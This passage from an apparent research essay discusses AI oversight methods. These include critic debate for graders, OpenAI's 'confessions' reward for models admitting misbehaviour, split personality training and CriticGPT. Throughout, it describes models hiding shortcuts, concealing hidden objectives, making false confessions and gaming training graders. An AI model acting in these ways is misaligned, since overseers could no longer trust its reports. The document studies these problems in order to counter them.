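| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes are not statistically significant, and the first shrinks to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairings that improved, the grader accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. Adding a second proposer-style consultant to the programming tasks did not produce the same gain, so the benefit doesn't come just from giving the grader more to read.

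Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the grader at recognizing wrong answers and the grader checks what the critic says. Neither condition held in the gpt-oss pairing. The grader did its own checking for 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when only the proposer argued, but for 16% to 31% when a critic argued too. It had started to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the study can't show how much each one matters.

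In 94% to 99% of cases, the grader reached the same verdict after the critic's opening statement as it did after all rounds of argument. A single independent critique therefore gives most of the benefit without the later rounds.

In the made-up example, lowering the false acceptance rate by ten points would raise the gain from investigating by only 0.03, to 0.195. The real effect on training is unknown, because Elasky and colleagues did not train any model on the labels. They also scored only whether the grader judged the answer correctly, so a critic that rejected a wrong answer for the wrong reason would have raised the score as much as one that found the real mistake.

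### Paying models to admit their own faults

An agent can sometimes report a shortcut that an outside diagnostician would have to discover. In December 2025, OpenAI introduced a method called confessions, which eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025) describes as a proof of concept. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* defines a confession as a second output, separate from the main answer, in which the model reports its own undesirable behaviour. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the main answer.

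This separation is central to the method. If a model lost the reward for a shortcut by admitting it, training would favour hiding the shortcut. OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), compares a confession to an "anonymous tip line" that rewards the model for turning itself in and lets it keep the reward it got by misbehaving. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that GPT-5 practised confessing in 25% of its training for this experiment and did ordinary tasks in the rest.

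*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which models trained to admit mistakes on simple factual questions also admitted to hidden objectives, which they had not practised admitting. *Split Personality Training* uses a different method, which trains a small set of extra weights to report honestly and keeps them switched off during normal work. This training therefore can't change how the main model does its tasks, whereas confession training changes the weights the model uses for those tasks.

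The main limit is that a model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't detected, so confessions are better suited to deliberate shortcuts than to honest mistakes. According to abhishuoza, who tried the method on a small scale, the honesty of confessions depended heavily on whether the model could check its own work. The refund agent would have had nothing to confess, because it had never opened the 2026 policy and had no information showing that $8 was wrong.

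A grader must also reject false confessions. Otherwise a model could earn the reward by admitting to common faults whether or not it had committed them, just as an investigator can succeed by listing ten common tendencies. A model trained to confess should also be compared with the same model before that training, when it is simply asked to confess, because a model with little reason to lie may already answer honestly.

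Leaving honesty unrewarded is risky too. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) found that after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the result of the task, models with similar task performance differed in how readily they disclosed failures, even when they had shared part of their training. A developer who retrains a model and sees the same test scores therefore can't assume that it still admits its mistakes.

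### Whether the skill would carry over

The best argument for paying models for correct diagnoses is that checking a diagnosis can be much easier than producing one. Someone looking for the cause of the wrong refund has to think of comparing the two policies, while someone checking the correct diagnosis only has to open both documents. This advantage is smaller for false diagnoses, because showing that a plausible explanation is wrong may take as much work as finding the true cause. A reward depends on judging those cases correctly too.

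The benefit of critiques can disappear on hard problems. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to choose between a working and a failing solution to a difficult programming problem, and critiques did not significantly help them choose correctly. The researchers had needed many attempts to obtain a working solution, but they generated only one critique per solution. They suspect that the critic had too little computation to find such subtle bugs.

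Planted faults and replay with a placebo both reduce reliance on a grader's judgement. This should lower the false acceptance rate and thereby increase the reward for investigating.

The best argument against the proposal is that a diagnostician may learn to find planted faults and little else. CriticGPT learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. In a more extreme example, the models that scored almost perfectly on planted errors did so only until researchers moved a cue in the log. A reward based on the labels for those errors would have given the models nearly the maximum reward.

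CriticGPT's results are still encouraging. On naturally occurring errors, it made fewer false claims and missed fewer problems than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. It also worked to some extent outside programming. CriticGPT objected to some answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, mostly on non-programming tasks, and a second reviewer agreed that 24% of them had a substantial problem. Without critiques, second reviewers found such problems in 6% of flawless-rated answers. Part of the difference arises because CriticGPT chose which answers to send for review.

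Training data made entirely of planted agent errors would also teach a diagnostician to always blame the agent. Weak models tend to blame the task too often, but a model that always blamed the agent would not help a developer whose tests are broken. The data should therefore include faulty tasks and runs with nothing wrong. Scout's training on natural failures avoids the traces that planting leaves, but people have to label the runs, and their disagreements end up in the labels.

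Rewarding a model for explaining finished runs may not make it good at supervising live ones, since GPT-6.1 Sol was much better at repairing failures afterwards than at preventing them.

To find out whether training has improved a model's diagnoses, researchers can test it on natural failures before and after training, with the diagnoses judged by people or by a grader that played no part in the reward. If the model's reward rises but its test results don't, it has learned to satisfy the training grader. Reliably detecting an improvement from 30% to 40% correct takes about 350 failures for each version of the model, or fewer if both versions diagnose the same failures.
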